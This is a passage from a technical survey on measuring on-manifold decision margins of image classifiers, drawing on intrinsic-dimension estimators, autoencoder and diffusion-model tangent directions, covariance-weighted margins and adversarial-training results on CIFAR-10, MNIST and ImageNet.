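| SVHN | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CelebA | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| MS-COCO | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

These figures may be much too low, because an accurate estimate needs a number of images that grows exponentially with the dimension. Suppose 50,000 points are spread evenly over a 20-dimensional cube. A smaller cube that holds one point on average has sides 58% as long as the whole cube's. A point's neighbours are therefore far away, and much of the region around it lies beyond the edge of the data, where there are no points to count. Reducing this 58% to 10% would take $10^{20}$ points.

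Pope and colleagues tested their estimator on 10,000 images of one dog breed, generated by a GAN with 128 latent coordinates. They fixed some coordinates and let the others vary, so the number of free coordinates was an upper limit on the dimension. With 20 neighbours, the estimate was 11.8 for 8 free coordinates, 27.9 for 32, 31.9 for 64 and 31.3 for 128. It was too high for 8 and hardly changed above 32. It may have levelled off because the GAN doesn't use all its coordinates, but the estimate also rose little when Pope and colleagues added noise with 256 independent dimensions to CIFAR-10. With five neighbours, it was 21 for the original images and 27.6 for the noisy ones.

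Other estimators give very different dimensions. For CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues report 7 from distances along a graph of neighbours, 11 from the two-nearest-neighbour method, and 96 from a method that tries to correct for curvature and uneven density. Salvatore and colleagues used the two-nearest-neighbour method on single classes of CIFAR-10 and got about 20, although a typical class shouldn't have a higher dimension than the whole dataset. The method tends to underestimate dimension, but it greatly overestimated that of the GAN's dog pictures when only ten coordinates were free.

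A single estimate per dataset also hides differences between classes. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) applied the same neighbour-based estimator to each class separately. The estimates varied widely between classes on every dataset except SVHN, much more than they did between random samples of one class.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether the classes lie on separate manifolds. They prove that a continuous decoder with a connected latent space can only produce a connected set of images. If the classes are separate, one generator per class should therefore do better than a single generator for all classes. With the same total computation, separate generators produced better images on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, while splitting the images at random instead of by class made the results worse. The evidence from SVHN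 was weaker. On CIFAR-100, separate generators did worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to the small number of images per class.

A dimension estimate can only set how many directions a margin search keeps. For CIFAR-10, the neighbour-based estimates suggest keeping at least 13, while the elbow rule for constrained margins selects 5.

### Directions from neighbouring images

One can find local directions by subtracting an image from each of its nearest neighbours in the training set. The differences span a subspace, and perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same subspace can be the rows of the matrix $P$ in the constrained margin's formula, $g/\|P\,\nabla g\|$. Each image then has its own $P$, and an iterative search would have to find new neighbours as it moved. Stutz and colleagues built subspaces from 50 neighbours in this way, but used them to measure distances from the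 manifold rather than to compute margins.

A line from an image to a neighbour cuts across the curve of the manifold. On a circle, the line to a neighbour 40° away is tilted 20° from the tangent, so about 12% of its squared length is perpendicular to the tangent. The lines to two neighbours at different distances span the whole plane, so a search in their subspace is unrestricted. Local principal component analysis reduces this problem by keeping only the directions in which the neighbours vary most, but it still needs close neighbours.

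Pixel distance makes this harder for photographs, because a picture's nearest neighbours may share its colours and layout but show a different object. Choosing neighbours only from the same class would remove some of the false directions this introduces.

*Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) describes a training method that uses a similar projection. The method estimates the tangent space at each training image, projects an adversarial displacement onto it, and uses the projection's length to set the size of that image's perturbation. Computing a local margin would involve projecting the gradient instead of the displacement.

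### Directions from a decoder

An autoencoder can supply local directions without a search for neighbours. Shamir and colleagues encoded an image, changed one latent coordinate slightly, decoded the result and subtracted the original reconstruction. Repeating this for each of the $m$ coordinates gives $m$ directions from $m+1$ runs of the decoder. For very small changes, the directions are proportional to the columns of the decoder's Jacobian $J$, whose entries are the rates at which each pixel value changes with each latent coordinate.

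The designer chooses the number of directions. Shamir and colleagues, who trained their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet autoencoders on just two classes each, acknowledge that they may have overestimated the dimension. The decoder can reproduce off-manifold detail if it has too many coordinates, and must leave out real variation if it has too few.

A decoder can also follow a curved manifold. Mouton saw no clear way to combine a curved model with DeepFool, which needs straight directions for its steps. A decoder solves this by providing new directions at every point. The search takes a small step in latent space, decodes the new point and recomputes the directions.

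### Two margins from one decoder

A distance in latent space differs from a distance in pixel space, so each decoder gives two margins. Let $g$ be the logit difference at the decoded image, $w$ its gradient with respect to the pixel values, and $\zeta$ a small change to the latent coordinates. The image moves by $J\zeta$, so a tie requires

$$g+w\cdot J\zeta=g+(J^{T}w)\cdot\zeta=0.$$

If the aim is to make the latent change as short as possible, $J^Tw$ takes the place of the gradient in the usual argument, and

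$$d_{\text{latent}}=\frac{g}{\|J^{T}w\|}.$$

If the aim is the shortest change in pixel space, the displacement $J\zeta$ has to lie in the space spanned by the columns of $J$. Only the part of $w$ in that space helps to reach the boundary. When the columns are independent, this gives

$$d_{\text{pixel}}=\frac{g}{\|P_Jw\|},\qquad P_J=J(J^{T}J)^{-1}J^{T}.$$

The two margins are equal when the columns of $J$ are perpendicular unit vectors, as the principal components in the constrained margin are.

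Otherwise they can rank classifiers differently. Suppose images have three pixel values and the decoder has two latent coordinates. A unit change in the first coordinate changes the first pixel value by 4, and a unit change in the second coordinate changes the second pixel value by 1. The third pixel value never changes. Classifiers C and D both have a logit difference of 2.

| Classifier | Gradient $w$ | $J^Tw$ | Pixel margin | Latent margin |
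|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | (1, 0, 3) | (4, 0) | 2 | 0.5 |
| D | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 2) | 1 | 1 |

C has the larger pixel margin, while D has the larger latent margin. Suppose the second latent coordinate is rescaled so that a unit change alters the second pixel value by 8. The set of images the decoder produces and the pixel margins stay the same, but D's latent margin falls to 0.125, below C's.

Latent margins are therefore as arbitrary as hidden margins unless something fixes the scale. Many decoders are trained with latent coordinates that roughly follow a standard normal distribution, so one unit is about one standard deviation. A short latent distance then means a common kind of variation is enough to reach the boundary. Stutz and colleagues consider limits on latent distance much more meaningful than limits on pixel distance.

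Principal components show what this scaling does. If the latent coordinates are the positions along all the components $p_k$, each rescaled to have variance 1, the latent margin is

$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{\sum_k\lambda_k\,(p_k\cdot w)^2}}.$$

For a linear classifier, the denominator is the standard deviation of the logit difference over the dataset. Directions with little variance automatically count for less, so there is no need to choose how many to keep, but they can still matter if the slope along them is steep enough. In the earlier example, where a low-variance coordinate carries half the class information, both coordinates contribute equally to the denominator, whereas a search restricted to the first component would ignore the second coordinate.

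The latent margin is also cheaper. A single backward pass through the classifier and decoder gives $J^Tw$, and the DeepFool step becomes

$$z\leftarrow z-\gamma\,\frac{g}{\|J^{T}w\|^2}\,J^{T}w.$$

Computing the pixel margin also requires $J^TJ$, which normally means computing every column of $J$ at each step. After several steps, the pixel length can be measured along the straight line between the first and last images or along the path through the images in between. Halfway around a circle of radius 1, the straight line is 2 long and the path is about 3.14.

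Stutz and colleagues searched latent space by taking up to 40 gradient steps to increase the classifier's loss, keeping each of ten latent coordinates within 0.3 of its starting value. This gives a success rate for a fixed limit. To get a margin, one would have to lower the limit until the search failed, or minimise the distance directly.

### When the decoder can't reproduce the image

All these formulas start from a decoded image, but an autoencoder rarely reproduces its input exactly. On CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues reported an average reconstruction distance about four times the on-manifold distance to the boundary. An error that large can change the logit difference considerably before the search begins, and the classifier may already assign the reconstruction to a different class.

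One could measure the margin from the reconstruction, but that margin would describe the classifier's behaviour on a different and usually blurrier image. Leaving out images whose reconstructions are classified differently would bias the sample towards images that are easy to classify.

Measuring from the original image to the decoded boundary point also has the drawback of including the reconstruction error. Suppose this error is 3, and the search then moves the reconstruction perpendicular to the error, by 1 for one classifier and by 2 for another. The total distances are √10 ≈ 3.16 and √13 ≈ 3.61. The second classifier's boundary is twice as far away along the manifold, but its measured margin is only 14% larger.

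A third option is to add the change in the decoded image, $\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)-\mathrm{dec}(z)$, to the original image. This keeps the detail that the decoder can't reproduce and starts exactly at the real image. The constrained margin also adds its changes to the original image, but along straight directions. The result may leave the manifold, because a change that suits the reconstruction may not suit the original. For example, if the reconstruction lacks an object's shadow, a change that removes the object will leave the shadow in the original image.

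Brown and colleagues' theorem implies that a single continuous decoder for all classes has to fill the gaps between separate class manifolds with images that don't belong to the data. A search from one class to another may find the decision boundary inside such a gap and count that point as on-manifold.

Using a separate decoder for each class, as Stutz and colleagues did, avoids the gaps. But if the classifier correctly labels every image the decoder can produce, the search will never reach a boundary and the margin has no finite value. The average margin over a set of images then depends on how one counts the images without a boundary.

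### Rotation, shear and other known transformations

For some kinds of variation, no training is needed. A program that rotates, shears, scales or shifts an image works as a decoder whose latent coordinates are the angle, the amount of shear and so on. The derivative of the image with respect to each coordinate gives one column of $J$. The starting image has no reconstruction error, because a rotation of 0° and a shift of zero leave it unchanged.

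For their letters, Stutz and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 90° in either direction, scaling factors from 0.75 to 1.15, and limited shifts and shears. The latent margin, unlike the pixel margin, depends on the units used for these transformations. Rotating a 28 by 28 image by 1° moves the middle of each edge by only about a quarter of a pixel, so it changes the image much less than shifting it by one pixel.

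These transformations cover only part of the manifold. They can rotate a letter but not change its typeface. The margin measured with them is therefore at least as long as the margin along the whole manifold. Rotating a photograph also requires inventing pixels at the corners, and a large enough rotation can change an image's true class, for example from 6 to 9.

Pope and colleagues used the same kinds of transformation to check their dimension estimates. With five neighbours, the estimate for untransformed letters was 3.2. It rose to 5.9, 7.8, 8.8 and 9.4 as they added one kind of transformation after another.

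### Why a diffusion model's score points to the manifold

Diffusion models learn the manifold by removing noise. During training, the model receives images with added random noise and learns to estimate the originals. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value and $h(y)$ the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy image $y$, weighted by their probability. The score is the gradient of the log density of noisy images, and it equals

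$$s(y)=\frac{h(y)-y}{\sigma^2}.$$

When the noise is weak, the likely originals are all close to the nearest point on the manifold, so the score points towards that point.

Suppose the data lie along the horizontal axis of a plane and have a standard normal distribution. At the point (1, 0.1) with $\sigma=0.1$, the score is about (−0.99, −10). The horizontal part points towards zero, where data are more common, and the much larger vertical part points back to the axis. At (1, 0.01) with $\sigma=0.01$, the score is about (−1, −100). As the noise shrinks, the pull towards the manifold grows, while the part of the score along the manifold barely changes.

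*Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) proves that the angle between the score and the direction to the nearest manifold point approaches zero as the noise disappears. The proof covers curved manifolds of finite extent on which the data have a smooth density that is never zero.

To find the manifold's local directions, Stanczuk and colleagues add weak noise to an image many times, compute the score at each noisy copy and collect the scores as the columns of a matrix. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives a set of perpendicular directions and how strongly the scores vary along each. Singular values are large for directions off the manifold and small for tangent directions, so the number of small values is the local dimension. The cut-off between large and small is placed at the largest drop in the values.

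A margin search could use the directions with small singular values as its matrix $P$. Finding them would take a lot of computation, since the method needs four scores per pixel value, or 12,288 for one CIFAR-10 image, and an iterative search would need a new set of scores at every step.

Stanczuk and colleagues compared the method with other estimators on data of known dimension, including the sine curve in 100 dimensions. Global principal component analysis here means a probabilistic version that selects the number of components automatically.

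| Data | True dimension | Diffusion model | 5 or 20 neighbours | Local components | Global components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine curve | 1 | 1 | 1 | 32 | 98 |
| Sphere | 50 | 51 | 34–36 | 51 | 51 |
| Pictures of squares | 100 | 100 | 34–38 | 78 | 99 |
| Pictures of blurred blobs | 10 | 12 | 9 | 10 | 136 |
| Pictures of blurred blobs | 100 | 98 | 35–40 | 18 | 985 |
| MNIST | unknown | 152 | 13–14 | 38 | 706 |

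The neighbour-based estimates are accurate at 10 dimensions but reach only about a third of the true value at 100. Local principal component analysis gives the wrong components even for the sine curve, so its directions are unreliable there too.

The MNIST figure of 152 is the estimate for the 9s, the highest for any digit. The estimate for the 1s is 66. Stanczuk and colleagues support these estimates with autoencoders, whose reconstruction error was still falling steeply at 14 latent coordinates and stopped falling much at around the estimated dimensions. This is only rough support, because an autoencoder can need more coordinates than the manifold has dimensions. For example, a circle has one dimension, but a continuous code needs two coordinates to give each of its points a different value.

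Later papers use the singular values differently. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) found that the stable rank, which measures the spread of all the values, is more robust than the largest drop. *Losing dimensions* (2024) computes the score along perpendicular directions instead of random ones and leaves out the largest singular value, which tends to be unstable.

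### Dimension without directions

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, introduced a much faster estimator called FLIPD. It measures how the density of noisy images changes with the amount of noise. If the data lie on a line in three-dimensional space, halving $\sigma$ concentrates them into a quarter of the cross-section, so the density on the line becomes four times as high. The log density therefore has a slope of −2 against $\log\sigma$, and adding the ambient dimension of 3 gives the correct dimension of 1. In general,

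$$\mathrm{FLIPD}(x)=D+\sigma^2\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla s(x)+\|s(x)\|^2\right)$$

when the diffusion model adds noise without rescaling the image. A few random vectors are enough to estimate the trace, so the method avoids the singular value decomposition. Kamkari and colleagues could even apply it to Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, by working in its latent space.

FLIPD returns a number but no directions, so it can't replace the principal components in a margin search. On natural images, its estimates also depend on the type of network in the diffusion model. Kamkari and colleagues recommend using the estimates to measure relative complexity, since they agree well with how much an image can be compressed.

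Their original proof covered only flat manifolds. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, extended it to curved manifolds of different dimensions, as long as there is a gap between them. The result holds for a perfectly learned score as the noise approaches zero. *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* (2026) studies how far FLIPD is from the true dimension when some noise remains, and how hard it is to estimate from a limited number of images. Errors in the learned score are an additional source of inaccuracy.

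The remaining noise matters because real images vary by different amounts in different directions. For normally distributed data with variances $\lambda_k$, FLIPD at the average image is

$$\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\sigma^2}.$$

If the standard deviations are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, this gives 1.5 for $\sigma=0.1$ and 2.5 for $\sigma=0.01$. Each direction counts fully only if the data vary along it by much more than the noise. This dependence on scale could also explain part of the disagreement over MNIST. Stanczuk and colleagues used noise levels as low as 0.009 per pixel value, which moves an image by only about 0.25, while neighbour-based estimates use the much larger distances between different handwritten digits. If real images vary at every scale, there is no single correct dimension to use in a margin search.

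### A denoiser instead of principal components

The derivative of the denoiser could provide local directions much more cheaply than the singular value method. Its Jacobian is

$$H=I+\sigma^2\,\nabla s.$$

For normally distributed data, the eigenvectors of $H$ are the principal components, and the eigenvalues are the fractions $\lambda_k/(\lambda_k+\sigma^2)$ from the previous formula. These are close to 1 in directions with much more variance than the noise and close to 0 in directions with much less, so $H$ works like the constrained margin's projection with a gradual cut-off. For a curved manifold, $H$ changes from image to image.

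*Classification-Denoising Networks* (2024) found this pattern in a trained image denoiser. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues showed large-scale features of the image, and those with the smallest looked like shapeless noise. Giving the denoiser the class label changed one example so little that the change had to be magnified 500 times for display. A separate denoiser for each class might therefore add little at that noise level.

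The natural first-order margin is

$$\hat d(x)=\frac{g(x)}{\|H\,\nabla g(x)\|}.$$

To project the gradient without computing the whole matrix, we can move the image slightly forwards and backwards along the gradient, denoise both versions, and divide the difference between the outputs by the distance between the inputs. Two runs of the denoiser would replace the 12,288 scores, which makes it practical to update the directions at every step of a search.

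A gradual cut-off lets some of the off-manifold gradient through. Suppose a CIFAR-10 gradient is spread evenly over all 3,072 dimensions, and $H$ has eigenvalues of 1 in the 20 on-manifold dimensions and 0.01 in the rest. The off-manifold part of the gradient has about 153 times the squared length of the on-manifold part. Multiplying by $H$ reduces this ratio to about 0.015, which is negligible. But if the off-manifold eigenvalues were 0.1, the ratio would be about 1.5, and the off-manifold part would still dominate the margin.

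The noise level replaces the number of components and would need the same kind of tuning. The denoiser has learned from noisy images, so a clean image is unusual input for it, and it may be better to add noise first and average $H\,\nabla g$ over several noisy copies. A trained network's Jacobian also need not be symmetric unless the network's design ensures it, as in *Classification-Denoising Networks*.

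There seems to be no published test of such a margin. The benchmark of 550 networks would be suitable, because all the networks trained on a dataset could share one denoiser. Training a denoiser could be difficult on Oxford Flowers and Oxford Pets, because their training sets are small and Zhang and colleagues had trouble training a GAN on them. The test should include random subspaces and simple smooth patterns for comparison, to show whether any improvement comes from the local directions.

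### Guided sampling

A diffusion model can also generate misclassified images directly. *NatADiff* starts Stable Diffusion from random noise and takes 200 denoising steps towards a chosen class. At some of these steps, it also follows the classifier's gradient towards a wrong class. The classifier was not trained on noisy images, so it receives the model's current estimate of the clean image.

Guiding a diffusion model with the classifier's gradient alone tends to produce an ordinary adversarial perturbation. An earlier method that did this produced images almost identical to those the diffusion model would have made without the classifier. Other latent-space searches could fail in the same way, because a flexible generator can reproduce tiny perturbations as well as natural images. NatADiff averages the classifier's outputs over several transformed copies of the image, since small perturbations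 often stop working after a rotation or a crop. It also steers the image towards a text prompt that names both classes, and it repeatedly adds and removes noise to correct images that drift off the manifold.

The images fooled a ResNet-50 96.9% of the time when the wrong target classes were chosen at random, and they fooled nine classifiers, including the ResNet-50, 56.8% of the time on average. A standard attack that perturbs existing images had a similar success rate on the ResNet-50 but averaged only 17.6% across the nine. Images that fool a classifier don't always look natural. Against a large transformer, random target classes led to visible distortions that inflated the success rate.

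DiffAttack, one of the methods in the same comparison, alters a given image instead of generating a new one, and limits the size of the change. The distance between the original and altered images would be an upper bound on a restricted margin, but DiffAttack isn't designed to find the shortest such distance.

Computation time is another obstacle. NatADiff takes about 103 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card, so 5,000 images would take six days per network, and all 550 networks in the benchmark would take nine years. Computing constrained margins takes one to two minutes per network.

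### Too few or too many directions

The margin comes out too long if the estimated manifold is missing one of the true directions, and too short if it includes an off-manifold direction. Suppose the logit difference is 4, and its slope is 2 in each of the two on-manifold directions and 6 in an off-manifold direction. The correct margin restricted to the manifold is 4/√8, or 1.41. An estimate with only one of the on-manifold directions gives 2, and an estimate with all three directions gives 0.60.

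For a ranking, these errors matter only if they affect some networks more than others.

On most of the benchmark's development tasks, the best rankings used fewer principal components than most estimates of the intrinsic dimension, which suggests that including too many components usually does more harm than including too few. These results are for fixed directions, which may follow the manifold at one image and leave it at another. With accurate local directions, a search might be able to use 20 or more dimensions without including off-manifold directions with steep slopes.

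Errors in the estimated directions can matter as much as the number of directions. In the CIFAR-10 example with an evenly spread gradient, tilting an on-manifold direction by 5° towards a random off-manifold direction typically changes the slope along it by about a tenth, while tilting it by 5° towards the off-manifold part of the gradient makes the slope almost six times as steep. In Mouton's measurements, the middle components contributed most per component to the shortest displacements, so an estimator that wrongly includes them among the tangent directions could distort margins much more than one whose errors are random.

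## What a restricted margin says about a classifier

Even with perfectly estimated directions, a restricted margin means something different from an unrestricted one, which describes the worst case over all changes to the pixel values. The restricted margin describes how far an image can vary in the ways that real images do before the prediction changes.

A classifier's predictions on the data don't determine its unrestricted margin. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries are an example for linear classifiers. For curved manifolds, *How to track your tangent space* (2026) restates a theorem by Anders and colleagues that a function can be zero everywhere on a manifold and still have almost any chosen gradient perpendicular to it. Adding such a function to the logit difference changes no prediction on the data, but it can bring the boundary much closer.

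Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and the logit difference is the horizontal coordinate. The point (0.8, 0.6) is then 0.8 from the decision boundary in a straight line and 0.93 from it along the circle. If we add ten times a point's distance from the origin minus 1, that is, 10(r − 1), to the logit difference, its values on the circle don't change, so the distance along the circle is still 0.93. But a straight step towards the centre now reaches the boundary after 0.07.

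According to *How to track your tangent space*, limited capacity and regularisation constrain the off-manifold gradient of trained networks, and in experiments, this part of the gradient was highly informative. Leaving it out may therefore discard evidence about how a network works.

### Distance in units of the data's spread

Restricting the search amounts to changing the measure of distance. Ordinary pixel distance weights every direction equally. One can instead measure a step by how unusual it is for the data. If the data have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the length of a displacement $\delta$ becomes $\sqrt{\delta^T\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$, and a step of one standard deviation along any principal component has length 1.

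For a linear logit difference $g$ with gradient $w$, a tie requires $w\cdot\delta=-g$. Writing $\delta=\Sigma^{1/2}u$ turns this into the ordinary problem for $u$, with $\Sigma^{1/2}w$ in place of the gradient. The shortest length is therefore

$$d_\Sigma=\frac{g}{\sqrt{w^T\Sigma w}},\qquad\text{reached by}\qquad \delta=-\frac{g}{w^T\Sigma w}\,\Sigma w.$$

The path follows $\Sigma w$ instead of $w$, so it turns towards directions in which the data vary a lot. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for distances of this kind. The covariance-weighted margin $d_\Sigma$ equals the latent margin from the earlier example with rescaled principal components.

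It differs from the constrained margin only in the weight it gives each principal component. For a linear classifier, every margin in the following table equals $g/\sqrt{\sum_k a_k(p_k\cdot w)^2}$, where $p_k$ is the $k$-th principal component and $a_k$ is its weight. The variance of $p_k$ is $\lambda_k$.

| Margin | Weight $a_k$ |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1 |
| Constrained, with $m$ components | 1 for the first $m$, 0 for the rest |
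| Covariance-weighted | $\lambda_k$ |
| Denoiser with noise level $\sigma$ | $\left(\lambda_k/(\lambda_k+\sigma^2)\right)^2$ |

If the first $m$ components had variance 1 and the rest had variance 0, the constrained and covariance-weighted margins would be equal. With real data, they can differ even along directions that both include. Suppose the data have standard deviations of 2, 1 and 0.1 along three components, and two classifiers each have a logit difference of 2.

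| Classifier | Gradient | Unrestricted margin | First two components only | Covariance-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | (1, 0, 5) | 0.39 | 2 | 0.97 |
| F | (0, 1.5, 1) | 1.11 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

E ranks first in the search along two components because its boundary is further away. But that boundary lies along the component with a standard deviation of 2, so ordinary variation reaches it more easily.

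The covariance-weighted margin $d_\Sigma$ also determines how likely a random change to an image is to switch the prediction of a linear classifier with two classes. If the changes are normally distributed with covariance $\Sigma$, the logit difference changes with standard deviation $\sqrt{w^T\Sigma w}$, and the prediction switches with probability $\Phi(-d_\Sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This probability is 16% for a margin of 1, 2.3% for a margin of 2 and 0.13% for a margin of 3.

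For this purpose, $\Sigma$ should describe the variation within a class, because the covariance of the whole dataset also includes the differences between classes, which a good classifier has to respond to. Suppose the logit difference averages 5 in one class and −5 in another of equal size, with a standard deviation of 1 within each. A typical image is then 5 standard deviations from the boundary if we use the within-class standard deviation, but only 5/√26, or 0.98, if we use that of the whole dataset. Moving the averages to 50 and −50 raises the within-class distance to 50, but the whole-dataset distance only to 1.00. The constrained margin also uses components from the whole dataset, but it has no such upper limit because it doesn't divide by their variance.

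### An attacker can leave the manifold

A large restricted margin doesn't guarantee security, because it leaves out off-manifold attacks, and an attacker doesn't have to produce natural images. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) argues that people can perceive on-manifold attacks but not off-manifold ones. It proves that, for ordinary networks with one hidden layer, a larger gap between the ambient and intrinsic dimensions increases vulnerability off the manifold without affecting generalization.

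This objection is correct, and anyone concerned with security needs the unrestricted margin too. But the unrestricted margin isn't enough if an attacker can make larger changes that look natural. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on ordinary images, pixel attacks, latent attacks, or both kinds of attack. The latent attacks changed the latent coordinates of a generative model that also received the class label, so that the image would keep its class. The table gives accuracy in per cent under each attack.

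| Training | MNIST, pixel | MNIST, latent | CIFAR-10, pixel | CIFAR-10, latent | ImageNet, pixel | ImageNet, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.9 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Pixel attacks | 95.5 | 15.5 | 50.2 | 8.5 | 38.9 | 7.2 |
| Latent attacks | 2.1 | 96.8 | 3.2 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Both | 95.7 | 96.0 | 49.8 | 28.5 | 37.9 | 20.5 |

Training on one kind of attack gave little or no protection against the other. Training on both worked almost as well as specialised training in most cases.

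The latent attacks can move an image a long way in pixel space, so they can succeed even when the unrestricted margin is large. That margin guarantees only that changes shorter than it, including on-manifold changes, won't alter the classifier's prediction. The attacks also start from a reconstruction of the image, and a poor reconstruction could cause some of the errors, especially on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

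Xiao and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that limited both the attack's pixel distance and which principal components of the image's own class it could use. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 12% when the attack could use the first 500 components, 22% with the last 500 and 5% with all of them. They call the first 500 on-manifold, but that is a generous estimate of the manifold's dimension, since 98 components account for 90% of the dataset's variance.

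Their results for an adversarially trained network are hard to use. With 1,000 components, they report accuracies of 59% and 66%. In the text they assign the lower accuracy to the last components, which would make those the more dangerous ones, but they conclude that the first components are. Both accuracies are also below the 73% they report for an unrestricted attack. A restricted attack can't lower accuracy more than the best unrestricted attack with the same limit, so either the limits differed or the unrestricted search was poor.

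### What adversarial training changes

A theoretical result by Xiao and colleagues suggests why training on pixel attacks does so little on the manifold. For normally distributed classes, they solve a slightly modified version of adversarial training exactly. The solution is the classifier that would be best if the variance $\lambda$ along each component were larger by a factor of

$$\frac12+\frac{1}{L\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac14+\frac{1}{L\lambda}},$$

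where a smaller $L$ corresponds to a stronger attack. With $L=100$, a variance of 1 grows by only 2%, but a variance of 0.0001 grows by a factor of about 110.

These variances are from the earlier example, where coordinates A and B are equally informative. The formula gives the following changes, with margins measured at a class mean.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on A | 1 | 0.98 |
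| Weight on B | 100 | 0.90 |
| Unrestricted margin | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Covariance-weighted margin | 1.41 | 1.01 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 84% |

Adversarial training makes the unrestricted margin 37 times larger by almost eliminating the classifier's use of B, but accuracy falls because B was useful. The covariance-weighted margin $d_\Sigma$ also falls. In this model it must rank the classifiers by accuracy, since accuracy is $\Phi(d_\Sigma)$, which increases with $d_\Sigma$.

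In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) looked for the same pattern in real networks. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with three methods that reduce sensitivity to input changes, each at a range of strengths. They estimated on-manifold directions with an autoencoder, added random noise either along or perpendicular to them, and measured how much the class probabilities changed.

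Ordinary networks were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. As each of the three training methods was made stronger, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell steadily while sensitivity to on-manifold noise stayed about the same. Beyond a certain strength, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. Srinivas and colleagues explain this pattern by splitting a penalty on the gradient into an off-manifold part and an on-manifold part. A network can reduce the off-manifold part without affecting its predictions on the data, but reducing the on-manifold part makes it harder for the network to tell the classes apart.

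However, a network can react less to a change without having a larger margin, because the slope is only the denominator of the first-order margin. If a network becomes less confident everywhere, its probabilities react less to any change, but its boundary may stay where it was. The fall in accuracy is therefore not evidence that networks with larger on-manifold margins are less accurate.

Tests with natural-looking distortions suggest that adversarial training can even make some on-manifold changes more harmful. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55% accurate under the most severe contrast change, compared with 86% for an ordinary network. It also did much worse on images with artificial fog. Both distortions change an image smoothly over large areas, as the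 leading principal components do. The adversarially trained network did better on blurred and noisy images.

Keeping training examples close to the manifold can help in other ways. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) reports that, without a constraint, adversarial training examples drift far from the manifold of their class. Limiting this drift made networks more robust to pixel attacks on the rare classes of an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, so on-manifold training and pixel robustness are not always as separate as Xiao and colleagues found. In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025), a detector of AI-generated images generalized better after training on latent attacks than on pixel attacks, though both kinds of training improved on the baseline.

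### When the true class changes

A larger restricted margin is not always better, because a classifier should change its prediction where the true class changes along a path on the manifold.

Even small pixel attacks can have this problem when a network is robust enough. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a CIFAR-10 network that classified 73.7% of 10,000 attacked images correctly, a record at the time. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify the other 2,629 images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four classified it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. The 727 images that failed this test either showed an object of a different class or had become ambiguous.

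More than a quarter of the network's apparent errors were therefore not clearly errors. The three people averaged about 64% accuracy on these images after the attack, roughly 25 percentage points lower than on the originals. The exact share is uncertain because there were only three people, all from the research team, but the drop shows that the attack removed real evidence of the class.

The problem should be worse for restricted margins, because natural variation turns one class into another. It matters less when one averages over images from both sides of a border. Suppose two images lie at 0 and 6 on a line, with the true border at 3. A classifier with its boundary at 3 has margins of 3 and 3. If the boundary is at 4, the margins are 4 and 2, so the average is still 3. If the boundary is at 3 but the classifier also assigns the wrong class between 1 and 1.5, the margins are 1 and 3, with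 an average of 2. The extra region of errors lowers the average margin, but the misplaced boundary leaves it unchanged, so the average can't be used to distinguish a misplaced boundary from a correct one.

The argument also requires the classifier to assign the two images different classes. A network that gives every input the same class has no boundary and an infinite margin. The 550 networks in the public benchmark avoid this problem because they all fit their training images almost perfectly. Margins are much harder to interpret if networks fit their data to different degrees.

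Srinivas and colleagues suggest that a classifier should be no more robust than the best possible classifier for the task. They also point out that the best possible classifier doesn't react to every on-manifold change. For example, a change of background in a photograph is a natural variation, but it should never affect the prediction if the background is unrelated to the class. A longer margin is always better in such directions, but in directions that change the object itself, it is better only up to the true class boundary. A margin restricted to the whole data manifold combines both kinds of direction.

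### Noise in real images

Real images also vary off the manifold, because cameras add noise and compression slightly alters pixel values. Ford and colleagues report that an ImageNet network trained on noisy images was 57% accurate on images with severe added noise, but only 10% accurate after the same images were JPEG-compressed, a change people can hardly see.

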